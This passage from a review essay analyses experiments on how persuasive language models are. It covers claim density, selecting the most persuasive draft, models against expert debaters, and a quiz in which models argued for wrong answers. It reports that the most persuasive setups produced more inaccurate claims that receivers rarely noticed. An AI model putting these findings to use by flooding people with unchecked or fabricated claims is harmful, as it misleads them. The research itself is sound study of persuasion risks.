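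Hackenburg and colleagues compared the average number of claims under each prompt with receivers' average agreement after the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more agreement. The correlation was 0.77, but because each set of conversations used only eight prompts, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.09 to 0.99.

The norms prompt fits this pattern poorly. In the third experiment it produced almost eight more claims per conversation than the basic prompt, which at 0.30 points each should have added about 2.3 points, but it was 0.9 points less persuasive. Many of its claims were presumably about what other people think. The kind of claim may therefore matter as well as the number, if poll figures are less convincing than evidence about the policy itself.

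Additional claims also seem to have diminishing returns. In the third experiment, the information prompt produced 17.5 more claims than the basic prompt and gained 2.81 points, or 0.16 points per added claim. In the other three sets of conversations, where it added about six claims, the gain was 0.22 to 0.41 points per claim.

GPT-4o might overcount claims in a text that merely sounds factual. To check for this, the researchers repeated the analysis with receivers' own ratings of how much they had learned, and the correlation with agreement rose to 0.90. But people who have just changed their minds may be more inclined to say they learned something.

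Across every combination of model, prompt and training, claim density accounted for 44% of the explainable variation in persuasive effect. The share was 75% among models whose final training came from commercial developers. Giving the model personal information about the receiver increased the persuasive effect by only 0.43 points on average.

### Gains from persuasion training

The study's largest percentage gain came from a method the researchers call persuasion training. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change the receiver's opinion. In new conversations, the persuader drafted at least 12 replies per turn, and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect. Despite the name, the method doesn't change the persuader's own weights.

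Choosing among drafts raised the persuasive effect of the small model Llama 3.1 8B by 51%, from 5.9 to 9.0 points, making it about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average, perhaps because their drafts were too similar for the choice to matter much. Training the Llama models directly on about 9,000 successful conversations had no significant effect.

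Choosing between drafts also increased the number of claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues treat as further evidence that information drives persuasion. But the Llama models made only 1.15 more claims per conversation and became 2.32 points more persuasive. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would explain about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The selecting model must have favoured replies with other useful qualities, which the study doesn't identify.

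The number of claims could explain more of the difference in persuasiveness between two versions of GPT-4o. Under prompts other than the information prompt, the March 2025 version made 6.5 more claims per conversation than the August 2024 version and was 3.3 points more persuasive. At the same rate of 0.30 points per claim, the additional claims would account for 1.9 of those points.

### Models against expert persuaders

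A model can produce a page of facts in seconds, so if the number of claims matters, it should have an advantage over even a very skilled person. The 2026 study tested this with six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all given the information prompt. Receivers discussed one of ten British policies without knowing whether their partner was a person or a model.

The strongest human opponents were 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. They helped choose the policies, had about eight hours of paid research time and could win up to £1,000. The models still beat them by 4.6 points, the winners of a four-round persuasion tournament by 5.6, professional canvassers by 5.9 and randomly chosen online workers by 8.2. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each of the 318 human persuaders, and none exceeded the models' average.

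Forty-three of the debaters then returned for eight hours of coaching, during which they could practise against the AI, read its strategy prompt, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the receiver, and see what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they made 54% more claims per conversation, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could have been due to chance. When the models' effect was estimated separately for each study, the models led the debaters by 6.0 points before the coaching and 4.1 after it.

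The debaters made few claims even after coaching, so the coaching result may not be evidence against the importance of claims. Their increase of 1.6 claims, or 54%, implies that they went from about three claims per conversation to about four and a half, while the models averaged 37.

### A model at human speed

The most informative test removed the models' advantage in speed and length. Debaters had written about 54 words per message and spent 95 seconds on each, while the models had averaged 294 words and replied in under a second. In the constrained condition, the models had to write about as much as the debaters and wait about as long before each message appeared.

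The models followed word limits only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the target each day:

next target = (E − p × M) ÷ (1 − p)

The target length for the model's next message is (E − pM) ÷ (1 − p), where E is the debaters' average message length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already complete. If E is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, the next target is (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6, or 45 words. This procedure matches the model's average length to the debaters' over the whole experiment, but single messages can still be longer or shorter.

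The constrained models did no better than the coached debaters (estimated difference 0.0 points, 95% confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Limiting the models to human speed and length had reduced their persuasive effect by 4.2 points.

Receivers also rated the constrained models about 12 points lower than the unconstrained ones on argument strength and on how much they felt they had learned. Ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much, while the constrained models seemed more human to receivers. This pattern is what one would expect if the constraint worked mainly by removing information.

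But the constraint changed message length, reply speed and the number of claims all at once. The next table compares the three conditions. The word totals are average message length times average number of turns, and the debaters' number of claims is calculated from the percentage increase after coaching, so both are approximate.

| Condition | Words per message | Turns | Total words | Claims per conversation | Effect compared with coached debaters (points) |
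|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coached debaters | 59 | 4.7 | 280 | 4.6 | 0 |
| Constrained models | 55 | 6.4 | 350 | 12 | 0.0 |
| Unconstrained models | 294 | 6.5 | 1,900 | 37 | +4.1 |

The first two rows suggest that the number of claims alone doesn't explain the result. The constrained models made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters and were no more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues relate persuasion to the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling has the same effect. On that scale, if going from 12 claims to 37 adds 4.2 points, going from 4.6 to 12 should add about 3.6, but the confidence interval rules out a lead that large.

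Total length fits these three conditions better than the number of claims does. The constrained models wrote only slightly more than the debaters, and the same calculation with words instead of claims predicts a lead of about half a point for the models. Perhaps a claim needs explanation to be persuasive, and a 55-word message is too short to explain two or three. Or the debaters may have been better at something else that made up for having fewer facts. The long wait could also have made the models less persuasive, although receivers stayed for as many turns as they did with the fast versions.

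### Evidence across conditions

Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or a version of a model. The average number of factual claims in a condition accounted for 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect (R² = 0.89). The fit was about as close for the human conditions alone (R² = 0.89) and for the models alone (R² = 0.90).

Thirteen averages are few, and they differ in much more than the number of claims. Elite debaters, for example, know more about policy than random online workers, have more practice, and prepared for hours. All of this would help them cite facts, but also choose good arguments and answer objections. The human figure is even weaker evidence, because these experiments had only four types of human persuader. With four points, two unrelated quantities would produce an R² of 0.89 or higher about 6% of the time.

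A high R² between averages also doesn't mean that the number of claims predicts the outcome of a particular conversation. Averaging removes the differences between individual receivers, which are usually much larger than the differences between persuaders.

Two other results support the causal interpretation more directly. In a model that included both the number of claims and the number of words, claims had the stronger relationship with persuasion, even though errors in counting claims should have favoured words. The number of claims also predicted which human persuaders did better, so the pattern isn't just a difference between people and machines. However, people who know more facts about an issue may also argue better about it in other ways.

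After adjusting for the number of claims, the gap in persuasiveness between models and people was small and not statistically significant when the constrained models were excluded. When they were included, people were an estimated 1.4 points more persuasive than models that made the same number of claims, with a confidence interval from −0.1 to 3.0. This gap is a smaller version of the mismatch in the constrained condition.

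The evidence that models are more persuasive when given more room to present information is strong, because both the information prompt and the constraint were randomly assigned. The evidence that the number of claims itself causes this effect is weaker. Settling this would take an experiment that changes the number of claims while keeping length and delay fixed. Confident wording is a less likely explanation for why the models were more persuasive than the human persuaders, since the models used fewer maximizers.

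### Why more claims might persuade

If the number of claims does matter, it could matter for at least three reasons, and Hackenburg and colleagues say they cannot distinguish between them with their data.

Each claim might add a little to the case. Someone deciding whether to support a new railway might move two points toward support on hearing about journey times, one on hearing about jobs and another on hearing about emissions. If the facts were unrelated and equally strong, support would rise in a straight line with the number of claims. But the persuader probably uses the best facts first, and later ones overlap with them, so each additional claim would add less.

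Alternatively, most claims might not persuade a given person, and a longer list is more likely to include one that does. Suppose each claim independently has a 5% chance of persuading a particular person. The chance that at least one of n claims succeeds is then 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is 14% for three claims, 46% for 12 and 85% for 37. A persuader who knew in advance which claim would work could do as well with that one as with all 37. Personal information helped only a little in the 2025 study, which suggests that models couldn't reliably predict which claim would work from a person's age, politics and stated reasons.

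The third possibility is that people don't weigh each fact, or even remember it, but conclude that a position with so much evidence behind it is probably right. In that case, weak or barely relevant claims would persuade people almost as well as good ones.

A persuader needs good evidence if every claim counts on its merits, but can persuade with padding if quantity is only a cue. An experiment could separate these explanations by adding irrelevant but true facts to an argument, which should help only if quantity is a cue. Asking receivers afterwards which fact changed their minds would help test whether one fitting claim persuaded them, though people aren't always good at explaining their own opinions.

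### Persuasion and accuracy

Most of the models' claims in the 2025 study were reasonably accurate. A version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each one from 0 to 100, and 81% scored above 50. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers. But the conditions that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

With the information prompt, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made about three times as many claims as it did with other prompts, but 62% of them were accurate, compared with 78% with the other prompts. Receivers therefore got roughly ten more accurate claims and eight more inaccurate ones per conversation. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing new evidence runs out of facts it can reliably reproduce, but the study didn't test this explanation.

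Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, prompt and training. They used part of the data to predict which conversations would be most persuasive, then measured the effect of the top 500. These moved opinions by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4. They contained an average of 22.5 claims instead of 5.6, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate instead of 16%.

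These results do not show that false claims persuade better than true ones. The researchers told Llama 3.1 405B that it could make up evidence whenever this would be more persuasive than the truth. Its persuasive effect was 0.73 points lower than with the ordinary information prompt, but the difference could be due to chance. The test was weak because the permission to lie raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Reinforcement learning for persuasion can increase fabrication much more.

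The trade-off isn't inevitable either. These are the results for four commercial models with the information prompt in the third experiment:

| Model | Claims per conversation | Accurate claims | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10.9 | 84% | 10.4 |
| GPT-4.5 | 22.3 | 72% | 15.5 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 27.8 | 62% | 15.4 |
| Grok-3 | 35.3 | 45% | 11.8 |

GPT-4.5 was as persuasive as the newer GPT-4o while making fewer claims and getting more of them right. Grok-3 made the most claims but was almost four points less persuasive than GPT-4.5. Its inaccuracy might be the reason, but the number of accurate claims doesn't explain the difference, because both models made about 16 per conversation. Grok-3's facts may have been less relevant or less well explained.

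The results of the two studies conflict on whether accuracy matters. In the third 2025 experiment, each additional claim was associated with 0.31 points more persuasion, but replacing an accurate claim with an inaccurate one was associated with 0.30 points less. Adding an inaccurate claim was therefore associated with almost no change in persuasion. This analysis compared whole conditions, so a single model that was both inaccurate and unpersuasive, such as Grok-3, could have strongly influenced the result.

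In the 2026 study, accurate and inaccurate claims had about equally strong relationships with persuasion. The number of accurate claims alone predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). Hackenburg and colleagues take this to suggest that persuasion depends on how many claims a persuader makes, whether or not they are true. But with only 13 conditions, one or two models that made many inaccurate claims could account for that difference.

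There is better evidence that receivers failed to notice false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate correlated at only 0.05 with receivers' belief that their partner had lied or made things up. Receivers' feeling of having learned a lot correlated just as strongly with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. A receiver who hears 37 claims in 14 minutes can't check many of them. The persuader's honesty therefore depends mostly on the people who build and instruct the model.

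### How long the effects last

Opinions drifted back over the following months. One month after the first 2025 experiment, a conversation with GPT-4o still had an effect of 3.2 points, compared with 3.0 points for a single 200-word message, although the estimate for the message is imprecise. The conversation's effect had initially been almost three points larger than the message's. If conversations persuade people more at first because they contain more information, the benefit of that extra information may be short-lived.

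In the 2026 study, the models' effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 within five to ten months. Human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The models' effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'.

These results also provide some evidence that receivers were not merely impressed by the number of claims. Psychologists have found that opinions tend to fade faster when people adopt them without much thought. If a rapid stream of claims had left receivers little chance to think of objections, the models' effects might have faded faster than those of human persuaders. Instead, the models retained 14% of their original effect and the human persuaders 5%. This evidence is weak because both remaining effects are small and uncertain.

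### Outside the laboratory

So far, persuasion on this scale has appeared mainly in paid experiments, and Velez and colleagues' everyday chatbot had little effect. The importance of claims helps explain this difference. An unconstrained model in the 2026 study wrote about 1,900 words per conversation, which takes around eight minutes to read. Participants had agreed to take part and received about £12 an hour. Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would sustain such demanding political discussions in their own time. They cite early evidence that the conditions in which models persuade best may be the hardest to reproduce. Participants in the 2025 study continued for seven turns on average when their fee required only two, which suggests that some people find these conversations interesting, although these participants had already chosen to take a survey.

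Reach may therefore matter more than persuasiveness. Suppose 5% of voters had one conversation with a model, and the effect on them months later was 1.9 points. Average opinion in the electorate would move by about 0.1 points. Doubling either the model's persuasiveness or the number of people reached would add another 0.1.

The experiments may underestimate what a determined campaign could do. In most cases, participants had only one conversation about each issue, while a chatbot could return to the same subject every week. No one has tested whether repeated conversations maintain the effect or whether people stop listening. Campaigns already reportedly use AI to exchange text messages with voters, and studies have not found that labelling messages as AI-generated makes them less persuasive. But a text message has room for only one or two claims, so the constrained models, which wrote about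 55 words per message, are probably a better guide to how persuasive such exchanges would be than the models that wrote 294.

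## Length, complexity and confident wording

Longer messages have room for more claims, but length itself may also persuade by making an argument look thorough. Models also tend to write sentences that are harder to read than people's, and they can sound more certain. The quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues offers the most detailed evidence on these features. It linked part of a model's lead over human persuaders to confident wording, but the 2026 study of expert persuaders did not reproduce this finding.

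### Persuasion in a quiz

Liu and colleagues recruited 1,242 Americans and assigned 354 to be persuaders and 888 to take a quiz. Of the quiz takers, 354 chatted with a human persuader, 354 chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 180 worked alone. Some questions were true-or-false trivia. Others offered the right answer and an invented one, such as whether the Incas or the "Shiamesh" lacked a written language. The rest were forecasts, such as whether Tesla's share price would be higher in two weeks. Each quiz taker and persuader had two to three minutes per question.

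Claude's compliance rate was 7.6 points higher than the human persuaders', mostly because it did better when arguing for wrong answers.

Talking to Claude made quiz takers much more confident in their answers without making them more accurate overall. People who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right and reported 66.5% confidence. Those who talked to Claude reported 78.9% confidence, but their accuracy averaged about 69%, with 82.4% on the truthful questions and 55.1% on the deceptive ones.

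### Longer and harder text

Claude wrote about five times as much as the human persuaders, even though it was prompted to be very concise and casual, skip greetings and make the occasional typo. The table also includes DeepSeek v3, the persuader in a follow-up study.

| Average per question | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | DeepSeek v3 | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 69.9 | 51.1 | 14.2 |
| Words per sentence | 10.9 | 9.2 | 5.4 |
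| Flesch–Kincaid grade | 8.2 | 7.1 | 3.5 |
| Difficult words | 17.6 | 13.5 | 2.4 |
| Difficult words as a share of all words | 26% | 28% | 18% |
| Type-token ratio | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.88 |

Claude used more than seven times as many difficult words as the human persuaders did, mostly because it wrote more. The human persuaders had a higher type-token ratio, but this doesn't show that they had a richer vocabulary, because shorter texts score higher on that measure.

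### The mediation analysis

Liu and colleagues used mediation analysis to find out which differences might explain Claude's lead. For each feature, they multiplied the difference between Claude's and people's use of it by the change in compliance associated with that feature. A feature can therefore explain part of the lead only if Claude and people used it to different extents and its use was associated with a change in compliance.

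Claude used 0.15 more maximizers per 100 words than humans did, and each additional maximizer per 100 words was associated with 10.4 points more compliance. Multiplying the two figures gives about 1.5 points. Liu and colleagues made the same calculation for length, hedges, boosters (words such as "very" and "really" that mark a high degree) and positive or negative tone, then analyzed all five features together.

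| Feature | Claude compared with people | Points explained, feature alone | Points explained, joint analysis | Significant in joint analysis? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | +622 words per quiz | 6.5 | 4.8 | No |
| Maximizers | +0.15 per 100 words | 1.5 | 1.4 | Yes |
| Boosters | −0.46 per 100 words | 0.0 | 0.3 | No |
| Hedges | −0.60 per 100 words | −0.4 | −0.2 | No |

Hedges and boosters don't explain Claude's persuasiveness, since neither had a clear relationship with compliance. Claude hedged less than people did, but quiz takers were about as likely to follow a persuader who hedged a lot as one who hedged a little. Tone doesn't explain it either, because although positive wording was associated with more compliance, Claude's tone was about as positive as people's.

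The estimate for length in the joint analysis is more than three times the estimate for maximizers, and it is not statistically significant only because it is so imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.4 to 10.9 points, so length could explain all of Claude's 7.9-point lead in this analysis or none of it. This result is too uncertain to support Liu and colleagues' conclusion that length is not enough by itself.

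The analysis estimates the effect of length by comparing Claude's longer chats with its shorter ones, and people's longer chats with their shorter ones. The published standard error implies that the total length of a persuader's messages typically varied by about 160 words within each group. The gap between the groups was almost four times as large, so the analysis has to extrapolate far from a weak relationship, which makes the estimate imprecise. The estimate for maximizers is more precise because Claude and the human persuaders overlapped much more in their use of them.

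### Did the maximizers cause compliance?

A rate of 0.15 per 100 words is tiny. Claude wrote about 700 words in a ten-question quiz, so it used roughly one more maximizer per quiz than it would have at the human rate. For a person who wrote 140 words, one extra "totally" would raise the rate by 0.7 per 100 words, and the analysis would predict seven points more compliance. One word is unlikely to have such a large effect. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that maximizers may stand in for features of the text that they didn't measure.

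The quiz taker's responses may also affect how the persuader writes. In one of the sample chats, DeepSeek calls a true statement about Darwin's ship "totally made up" after the quiz taker has already agreed that it is false. If persuaders become more emphatic once they are winning, maximizers will predict compliance without causing it. Objections may also make chats longer by giving the persuader more to answer, which would make long chats look less persuasive than they are.

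Chance differences between quizzes could also make maximizers appear to raise compliance. The experiment assigned each question separately to truthful or deceptive persuasion, so some quiz takers got seven truthful questions and others got three. At Claude's average rates, expected compliance would be about 76% with seven truthful questions and 59% with three. If persuaders also sound more certain when telling the truth, quizzes with more truthful questions will tend to have both more maximizers and higher compliance. The published analysis doesn't appear to adjust for this.

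The word list is another weakness. It contains only eight maximizers: "absolutely", "completely", "entirely", "extremely", "fully", "perfectly", "totally" and "ultimately". Liu and colleagues mention "definitely" as an example of Claude's confident style, but it isn't on the list. In the four sample chats, Claude uses "definitely" five times and none of the listed words.

The other lists include many ordinary words. "Right" and "too" count as boosters, so Claude gets one for "the right answer" and another for saying that a painting sold for 120 million "at auction too". "About" counts as a hedge even in "darwin wrote about beagles". One human persuader warned a quiz taker "you'll be wrong if you do" and claimed to have read all of Darwin's letters to the ship's captain. This argument is very confident, but it contains no listed maximizer or booster.

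Errors like these usually make real relationships harder to detect, so finding no relationship for hedges and boosters is only weak evidence that they don't matter. The result for maximizers is harder to explain by counting errors, but it is a correlation from an analysis Liu and colleagues did not plan in advance.

### DeepSeek's confident style

In the follow-up study, DeepSeek v3 used maximizers more often than Claude but was less persuasive, so a confident style doesn't guarantee success. On the trivia and invented-answer questions, which both studies included, compliance was 67.2% with Claude, 62.6% with DeepSeek and 59.3% with people. DeepSeek's lead over people could have been due to chance, although DeepSeek was significantly better than people at arguing for wrong answers.

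In the joint mediation analysis, DeepSeek's style added an estimated 3.2 points, including 1.6 from maximizers and 1.0 from boosters. But the remaining difference between DeepSeek and people was −4.6 points, which more than cancelled the gain, a pattern called suppression. Something the analysis didn't measure seems to have made DeepSeek less persuasive than its wording would predict. DeepSeek might have given worse reasons, been less responsive or annoyed people.

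DeepSeek might also have had a different audience from the human persuaders. The follow-up had no human persuaders, so Liu and colleagues compared DeepSeek with the people in the first study, and nobody randomly assigned quiz takers between the two. The mediation analysis estimates DeepSeek's overall effect at −0.75 points, although average compliance with DeepSeek was 3.2 points higher than with people on the same types of question. The paper doesn't explain this discrepancy, so the size of the hidden disadvantage is doubtful.

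### The conflict with the expert study

In the 2026 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, the models used fewer maximizers, boosters and hedges than the human persuaders did. Adjusting for all three didn't reduce the models' lead.

The two studies disagree about whether models use more confident wording than people, but neither shows that such wording is the main reason models are persuasive. In the quiz, maximizers explained only 1.4 points of Claude's 7.9-point lead, so a model that used no more maximizers than people could still have had most of that lead.

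Different instructions could explain that disagreement. Claude's quiz prompt called for quick, informal messages, while the models in the expert study had a prompt about facts and evidence. Modzelewski and colleagues found that models add more adverbial modifiers, a category that includes words such as "completely", when told to make a text more persuasive. The amount of emphasis therefore depends partly on the prompt. The two studies also used different models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in 2024, and its successors may write differently.

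Length also complicates the comparison. Suppose a debater writes 280 words with two maximizers and a model writes 1,900 words with six. The model's rate is less than half the debater's, but the reader sees three times as many maximizers. Whether the model counts as more confident depends on whether people respond to the rate or the total, and neither study establishes which.

The effect of confident wording may also depend on the task. In a quiz, someone who has never heard of Edvard Munch can judge an answer about him by little except how sure the persuader seems. But people deciding whether to support a housing policy already have opinions and values, which a word like "definitely" does little to address. That would make the same confident wording more effective in a quiz than in a political conversation.

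Results on persuasion often vary with the setting. In the meta-analysis by Hölbling and colleagues, the choice of language model, the format and the subject together accounted for 82% of the variation between studies, though none had a consistently significant effect alone. With only seven studies, a statistical model with several such factors can fit well by chance. A better test would use the same language models in the quiz and the policy conversations, and change only the words that express certainty.

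### Experiments that changed the wording

Some experiments have varied confidence and length directly, though they measured trust in a model's answers rather than persuasion in a conversation. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), people read explanations of a model's answers, written at three lengths and three levels of certainty, the lowest being "I am not sure". People trusted the answers more at each higher level of certainty, whichever model had written the explanation.

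Longer explanations also raised people's confidence in the answers, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. This is stronger evidence than the quiz provides that length can make people more trusting, because the researchers chose the length and wording, so neither could depend on how well the conversation was going.

The result for certainty is less surprising, because "I am not sure" is a direct warning about the answer that a sensible reader should take seriously. An occasional "probably" is a much weaker signal, which may be one reason hedges didn't predict compliance in the quiz.

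Adding an explanation can have a similar effect. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether those answers were right or wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer with an explanation, only 17.2% of people got the question right. An explanation adds reasons as well as words, so this experiment doesn't isolate the effect of length.

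*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes that prompts for different persuasive styles produce texts of very different lengths, and that limiting length in the prompt can make the texts less persuasive. This effect is hard to attribute to length alone, because a shorter text may also lose its best evidence. The expert study had the same problem when it held models to human length and speed. Since the number of claims predicted persuasion better than word count in that study, length probably matters in political conversations mainly because it makes room for information. In short factual exchanges, readers can also take it as a sign of quality.

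These findings may not carry over to other languages. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) reports that 59% of GPT-4o's certainty markers in Japanese weakened the statement, while 80% of those in Mandarin strengthened it. People's reliance on the answers also varied by language. A plain statement may sound bold where hedging is normal and cautious where emphasis is normal, so a count of maximizers needs to be compared with what is typical in that language.

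### Complexity

In the equally persuasive arguments that Carrasco-Farré compared in 2024, the average reading grade was 13.3 for Claude 3 Opus and 12.2 for people. Carrasco-Farré measured variety of vocabulary with perplexity:

perplexity = 2^H, where H = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the word x's share of the text. A text that uses eight different words equally often has a perplexity of 8, and one that repeats a few words heavily has a lower perplexity. Claude's arguments averaged 111 and people's averaged 103.

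Earlier research suggests that complexity could make text either more or less persuasive. Easy text is usually more persuasive because readers can follow it with little effort. But readers might also take difficult text as a sign of substance, or think harder about it and find the argument convincing. Carrasco-Farré proposes that complexity may help Claude's arguments persuade, but only compared the texts and explicitly makes no causal claim. One of the four strategy prompts, which cast Claude as an expert in persuasion, produced arguments no harder to read than people's, so Claude doesn't always write at a higher reading grade level than people.

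The quiz doesn't settle the question either. Liu and colleagues suggest that Claude's more sophisticated language may have signalled expertise, but their mediation analysis didn't include reading grade or difficult words. A reading grade of 8 would be low for an essay and high for a chat message, so text at that level might impress chat readers but seem ordinary to essay readers. A direct test would give people the same argument at grade 6 and grade 12, with the same facts and about the same number of words. Neither study did this, and there is no good evidence that complex wording makes models more persuasive.

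### Formulaic structure

Models also tend to organise their arguments the same way each time. In *How Persuasive Could LLMs Be?*, Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025) had 62 master's students in Rome paste a prompt into ChatGPT and read the essay it produced. Half the essays were about using robots to care for elderly people, and half were about the four-day working week.

Most of the robot essays had six paragraphs. The introduction stated the position, two paragraphs supported it, two more raised and answered objections, and the last repeated the position. Most also opened with a clause such as "As populations age worldwide". The essays often listed things in threes and contrasted what something is with what it is not. Their metaphors were mostly stock phrases such as "fill the gap". Some of the answers to objections were weak and seemed to be included only because a rebuttal was expected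 at that point.

The students answered survey questions before and after reading. Their average rating of how useful technology is for supporting elderly people rose from 3.7 to 4.1 out of 5, but their agreement that robots could help in the home fell from 3.8 to 3.6. Of the 30 who reported their concerns about robots, 14 were as concerned as before, nine were less concerned and seven were more concerned.

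Raffini and colleagues suggest that heavier rhetoric may have made the essays on robot care less convincing than those on the working week. But the two topics differ in many other ways, and robot care raises more obvious ethical worries. The study had no control group, and nearly every student read an essay with the same structure, so it describes the formula in useful detail but doesn't test whether the formula helps or harms persuasion. Each student also read only one essay, so none could tire of the pattern through repetition.

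### Declining influence

The quiz takers did have that chance, because each dealt with the same persuader for ten questions. Claude's compliance rate started about 13 points above the human rate and fell by about one point per question, so its lead was about four points by the last question. DeepSeek's rate started about seven points above the human rate and fell by 0.8 points per question, while the human rate showed no decline.

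Nearly all of the decline in compliance with Claude came from questions where it argued for the wrong answer. Compliance on those fell by 1.58 points per question, or about 14 points over the quiz. When Claude argued for the right answer, compliance fell by 0.45 points per question, which could have been due to chance.

One explanation is that people got annoyed with Claude's style. Word repetition can't account for much, since 44.5% of the words in Claude's messages had already appeared in its earlier messages to the same person, compared with 43.4% for human persuaders. Repeated sentence patterns and rhetorical habits differed much more. Liu and colleagues had a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, list the repetitive features in each persuader's messages. It found an average of 5.3 features for Claude, 5.7 for DeepSeek and 3.1 for human persuaders.

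These differences are large, but the counts aren't adjusted for length. Claude wrote about 700 words per quiz and people wrote about 140, so Claude had far more chances to repeat a pattern. Comparing the human messages with samples of Claude's text of the same length would show how much of the difference remains.

The other explanation is that people learned not to trust Claude. Liu and colleagues looked at cases where Claude argued for a wrong answer but the quiz taker remained at least 80% confident in the right one. Compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% before such an experience to 60.5% afterwards. For DeepSeek it fell from 67.0% to 57.4%, and for human persuaders it barely changed, from 60.0% to 59.1%. The drop probably isn't only because well-informed people are more likely to catch a false argument and would comply less with deception anyway, since that should have produced a similar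 drop with human persuaders.

*Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), a paper on how models express doubt, describes research on people that fits this account. Confident speakers in that research seem persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. A human persuader who writes "I think it's false" would therefore lose less credibility by being wrong than a model that writes "definitely false". Confident wording might help on the early questions and hurt on later ones, which an average over the whole quiz would hide. In the expert study, by contrast, receivers rarely seemed to notice false claims, so a persuader could be wrong without losing credibility.

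Distrust explains the difference between right and wrong answers better than annoyance does. Claude influenced accuracy about equally in both directions, raising it by 12 points when truthful and lowering it by 15 when deceptive. If people had simply grown tired of its style, it should have lost influence whether it was truthful or deceptive. However, complete distrust would have made people ignore its truthful advice. The results fit best with people becoming more selective, for example by checking Claude's arguments against what they already knew and rejecting those that conflicted with it.

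Knowing that they were talking to a machine probably wasn't the main reason. About 91% of Claude's partners correctly guessed that it was an AI, but 51% of people with human partners also thought they were talking to an AI. Those who believed this complied about as much as those who didn't, and their compliance didn't clearly decline when the persuader argued for wrong answers. This comparison involves only 318 people and could have missed a modest effect.

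To separate annoyance from distrust, researchers could have Claude tell the truth on all ten questions while keeping its usual style. If compliance still fell, style would be the likely cause. They could also replace Claude halfway through with a persuader that has a new name but the same writing style. Distrust of the first persuader should then fade, at least partly, while irritation with the style should carry over. The answer would help researchers judge how long a model's influence lasts in everyday use. Claude had to argue for a wrong answer about half the time in the quiz, and a persuader that was usually right would give people far fewer reasons to distrust it.

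## Emotion, stories and moving people to act

Checkable facts are the best-supported way for a model to change opinions, but people also argue with stories, moral principles and appeals to fear or sympathy. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared eight strategy prompts in 2025, storytelling did no better than the basic prompt and moral reframing did slightly worse. That comparison measured only agreement. In later experiments with petitions, facts about the issue were among the best ways to change opinions but the worst way to get signatures.

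### Which appeals models use

Poungpeth and colleagues simulated 6,000 conversations, some with an instruction to be persuasive and some without. They turned 40 Reddit posts about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge into questions, had a model play the user, and collected replies from five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the techniques in these replies and in 372 popular Reddit comments on the same posts.

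Without an instruction to persuade, the models made logical appeals in 68.9% of their replies, compared with 22.6% of the Reddit comments. The Reddit commenters appealed to negative emotions more often than the models (by 10.3 percentage points) and gave more testimony from non-experts (by 7.8 points). The models' strategies also varied by subject, with encouragement appearing in 53.1% of replies about mental health but 19.6% of replies overall. When instructed to persuade, the models made logical appeals in 77.4% of replies and mostly stopped inviting users to reflect.

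Nearly every model reply contained at least one persuasive technique, compared with 63.4% of the comments. But the list of 40 techniques includes encouragement and framing, so most helpful advice will contain at least one of them. The audit measures only how often models use each technique. The users were simulated, so nobody's opinion could change, and Poungpeth and colleagues warn that a message containing a technique isn't necessarily persuasive.

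Whether models seem more logical than people depends on the people they are compared with. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (Wu, Zhang and Zhang, 2025) compared GPT-4 with American college debaters. Debaters prepare "evidence cards" by choosing extracts from a published source, marking the words to read aloud and adding a short summary. GPT-4 made its own cards from the sources that students had used for 30 cards, and the researchers scored both sets for credibility, emotion and logic.

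The two sets did not differ significantly in credibility or emotion. Frightening warnings, for example, appeared in 37% of the students' cards and 40% of GPT-4's. The students did much better on logic, with cause-and-effect reasoning in 97% of their cards compared with 37% of GPT-4's. GPT-4 relied more on widely accepted facts (47% against 20%).

Similar credibility scores were almost inevitable, because both sets used the same sources. Length may explain part of the difference in logic scores. Students marked an average of 67 words to read aloud and GPT-4 marked 24, and 24 words leave little room to explain how one thing leads to another. No audience heard the arguments, so the scores don't show which cards would have persuaded anyone.

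Models also use a lot of moral language. In Carrasco-Farré's 2024 comparison, arguments by Claude 3 Opus contained an average of 12.1 moral words, compared with 9.9 in people's arguments. "Suffering" appeared 111 times in Claude's arguments and nine times in people's, while people used "love" more often than Claude did. All four strategy prompts produced more moral language than people used, even the one for logical reasoning.

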